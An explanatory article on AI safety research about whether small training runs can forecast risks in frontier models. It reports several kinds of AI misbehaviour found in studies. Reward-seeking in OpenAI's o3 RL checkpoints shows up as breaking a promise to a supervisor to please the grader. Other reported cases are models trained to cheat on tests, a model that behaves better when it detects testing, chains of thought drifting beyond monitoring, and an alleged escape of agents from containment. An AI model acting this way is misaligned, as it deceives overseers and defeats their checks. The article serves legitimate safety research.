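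*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The company's models did not improve seven times as fast on the capabilities index. Before 2026, their abilities had grown quickly while the loss barely fell.

### Kaplan's reply

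Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December that a limit on loss would have three drawbacks. The most important one for forecasting is that loss does not include gains from RL. 机器之心 gives these figures from his post:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
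| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company. A rule that no OpenAI model may have a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The three Claude models have the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 10.5 points.

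These figures fit the rest of the evidence on RL. In the chess experiments, pretraining loss strongly predicted a model's score after a fixed amount of RL. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI changed the amount and kind of RL while the loss stayed almost constant. Forecasters can therefore use loss to help predict what a given RL method will achieve on a new base model, but they can't use it to detect that a company has started using a better method.

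The second drawback is that developers could easily make the loss look worse without doing much harm to the finished model. For example, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train with an additional objective. They would lose little by doing this, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss.

Kaplan's third concern is that developers would respond to a limit by doing more RL on smaller base models, which could be more dangerous. As early evidence, he compares four recent Claude models in an automated audit for misaligned behaviour (lower scores are better). Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have scored best partly because it behaves better when it detects a test.

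If the trend is real, a study of the smallest model would overestimate the problem in the largest. Small runs can therefore cause false alarms as well as false reassurance.

### How much progress would continue under a limit

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much models improve when their base models do not. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and fitted this formula:

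ECI = constant + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The coefficient c is how much models improve per year when their base models are equally good. Ivanov found c = 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that progress would have continued with perplexity fixed. The result hardly changed when he measured perplexity on web text instead of code.

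On this estimate, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the rate of progress. The estimate could be wrong in either direction for the leading companies. If pretraining were capped, they would probably spend more on RL, which could raise the rate. But developers of open models often train on the outputs of stronger models, and this would help them less if a limit also held back the strongest models. Ivanov himself is unsure that the result applies to closed models.

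Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models. The combination would miss less than loss alone, although only loss is available before RL begins. To forecast the other measures, a developer would still have to run some RL on the new base model.

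### Reward-seeking during OpenAI's RL

Besides improving problem solving, RL can give a model tendencies that its developers did not intend. Safety researchers would like to find these without training a frontier model.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied one such tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A reward-seeking model does what it believes will earn reward from the grader, the process that scores its answers, even when its developers or users want something else. Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a reward-seeking model then acts the same way as a well-behaved one.

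The researchers separated the two by changing the model's beliefs:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents which stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned the other on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to break a promise to a supervisor in order to finish.
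4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise. A large difference means that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

The team trained these beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise such a statement as a test. They applied the method to checkpoints from an RL run for o3 that aimed only to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

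| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The same trend appeared, less strongly, in 14 coding evaluations where the grader and another authority preferred different code styles. When neither authority was the grader, the model's preference changed comparatively little during RL, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoint had simply learned the documents better.

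Both checkpoints come from the same run, so comparing them shows how the tendency changed with the amount of RL. A researcher who had tested only the early checkpoint would have found a modest effect and could easily have underestimated the effect at the later checkpoint.

### A replication that found no effect

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the study during a course on AI safety. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints from before and after RL. As in the original, vigji trained the checkpoints on invented documents about what the grader and another authority prefer, then looked for a change in whose preference the model followed, but the original effect did not appear.

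One explanation is that reward-seeking depends on the base model. Olmo 3 has at most 32 billion parameters and is much less capable than o3. To favour the grader, a model has to recognise that something is scoring it and work out what the grader rewards, which may be beyond a weaker model.

The type and amount of RL could matter more than the base model. Højmark and colleagues also applied their measurement to a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward. That version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. If Olmo's RL was shorter, or gave the model fewer chances to earn rewards by cheating, a stronger base model given the same RL might not have become reward-seeking either.

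The starting points differ too. Olmo's developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning and preference training before this stage of RL, which may have already set some of its habits. The measurement could also have failed if the documents changed Olmo's beliefs less than they changed o3's.

The two studies can't distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could make progress by training Olmo to cheat for rewards and repeating the measurement. If the method detected reward-seeking in that version, the earlier result would be good evidence that Olmo's normal RL had not produced it. If the method still found nothing, the replication would be weak evidence about Olmo and even weaker evidence about frontier models.

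### Which traits RL makes more common

A theory of how RL spreads unintended traits could help researchers decide which small experiments to trust. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. For a training step, it can be written as

change in average trait = Cov(ω, z)

Here z is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which training changes that answer's probability. The covariance is positive if training reinforces answers with the trait more than other answers, which can happen even if the reward is not defined in terms of the trait.

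Suppose 10% of a model's answers refer to the grader, and a training step makes these answers 1.5 times as probable. Their share rises to 15%, and the covariance gives this 5-point increase. If the model never refers to the grader, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread in this way. A weak model that starts without a trait may therefore show no effect from RL, even though the same rewards would spread the trait in a stronger model. Reasoning RL has the same problem when correct answers are rare.

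Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several RL pipelines. Finding that the same pressure drives a trait in small and large models would give researchers a better reason to extrapolate from small runs than a matching trend in the trait alone. A small run could also reveal pressure toward a harmful trait before that trait becomes common.

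The choice of task can also hide a trait. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studied why RL sometimes makes chains of thought strange or unreadable, which makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. In his experiments, this drift happened specifically on new reasoning tasks, where RL could not draw the required behaviour out of the base model.

Researchers who work with small models often choose easy tasks so that the models earn enough rewards to learn. According to Koller, language drift is least likely on those tasks. But the condition for drift is relative to the base model, so a task that is new and difficult for a small model might reproduce the problem with little compute. Partial credit or hints could then supply enough rewards for the model to learn, as long as they don't change the behaviour under study.

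### Safeguards that carry over to larger models

Results for fixing known problems are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that reduce alignment failures. They studied ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each failure, an agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 processor, and tried to improve on the result.

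The team measured success by the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

headroom closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A method that raises a safety score from 60 to 80 out of 100 closes half the gap to a perfect score. The strongest methods reduced all ten failures and largely preserved the models' general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the target. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse.

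This is good evidence that researchers can develop some safeguards on small models and apply them to moderately larger ones. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, because the failures were already present and measurable in the small models. Reducing deception in a small model can't show whether a larger one will start to seek reward. The difference in size is also small compared with the 300-fold difference in compute in the Delphi forecast.

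Some safeguards get worse as models improve. OpenAI monitors its models by reading their chains of thought, and in his September essay Pachocki writes that the company can rely on this less and less. This is partly because better pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. A test on a weaker model, which needs to write out more steps, would overstate how reliable the method will be on a stronger one. Kaplan accepts that better pretraining could make this monitoring less reliable, but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well.

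### False reassurance and late discovery

How much should a developer learn from a small run that finds no problem? Let p be the probability, before the test, that the large model will have a harmful trait, and let d be the probability that the small run would reveal the trait if so. If the small run never gives false alarms, the probability after a negative result is

p_after = p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

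With p = 30%, the results are:

| Chance that the small run reveals the trait, d | Remaining probability of the trait |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 26% |

A negative result from an insensitive test only lowers the developer's estimate from 30% to 26%. If the developer treats the result as proof of safety and reduces other precautions, the test does more harm than good. For a base-dependent trait, d could be very low, and nobody can estimate it from small models alone.

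But waiting for frontier models has serious risks too. By the time researchers find a dangerous ability or tendency, the model already has it, and the test itself may cause harm. The Rupture Brief reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times during testing. The state says that hundreds of agents escaped containment in July and attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face for more than two days.

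Learning only at the frontier also limits who can do the research. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) says that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs. If outside researchers can't run these experiments, the public has to rely on the companies to look for and report problems. Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to, would help check the companies' findings but would not let many groups try different ideas.

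A small run that finds a harmful trait is worth acting on, even though the trait may be weaker at scale, because starting work on a remedy takes few resources. A small run that finds nothing should not by itself lead a developer to relax its safeguards. To make such a result more informative, researchers can first train the trait into a model of the same size and check that their test detects it. They can then repeat the test on checkpoints throughout the RL of the strongest model available, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did with o3, which gives them a chance to see a trait grow before training ends.
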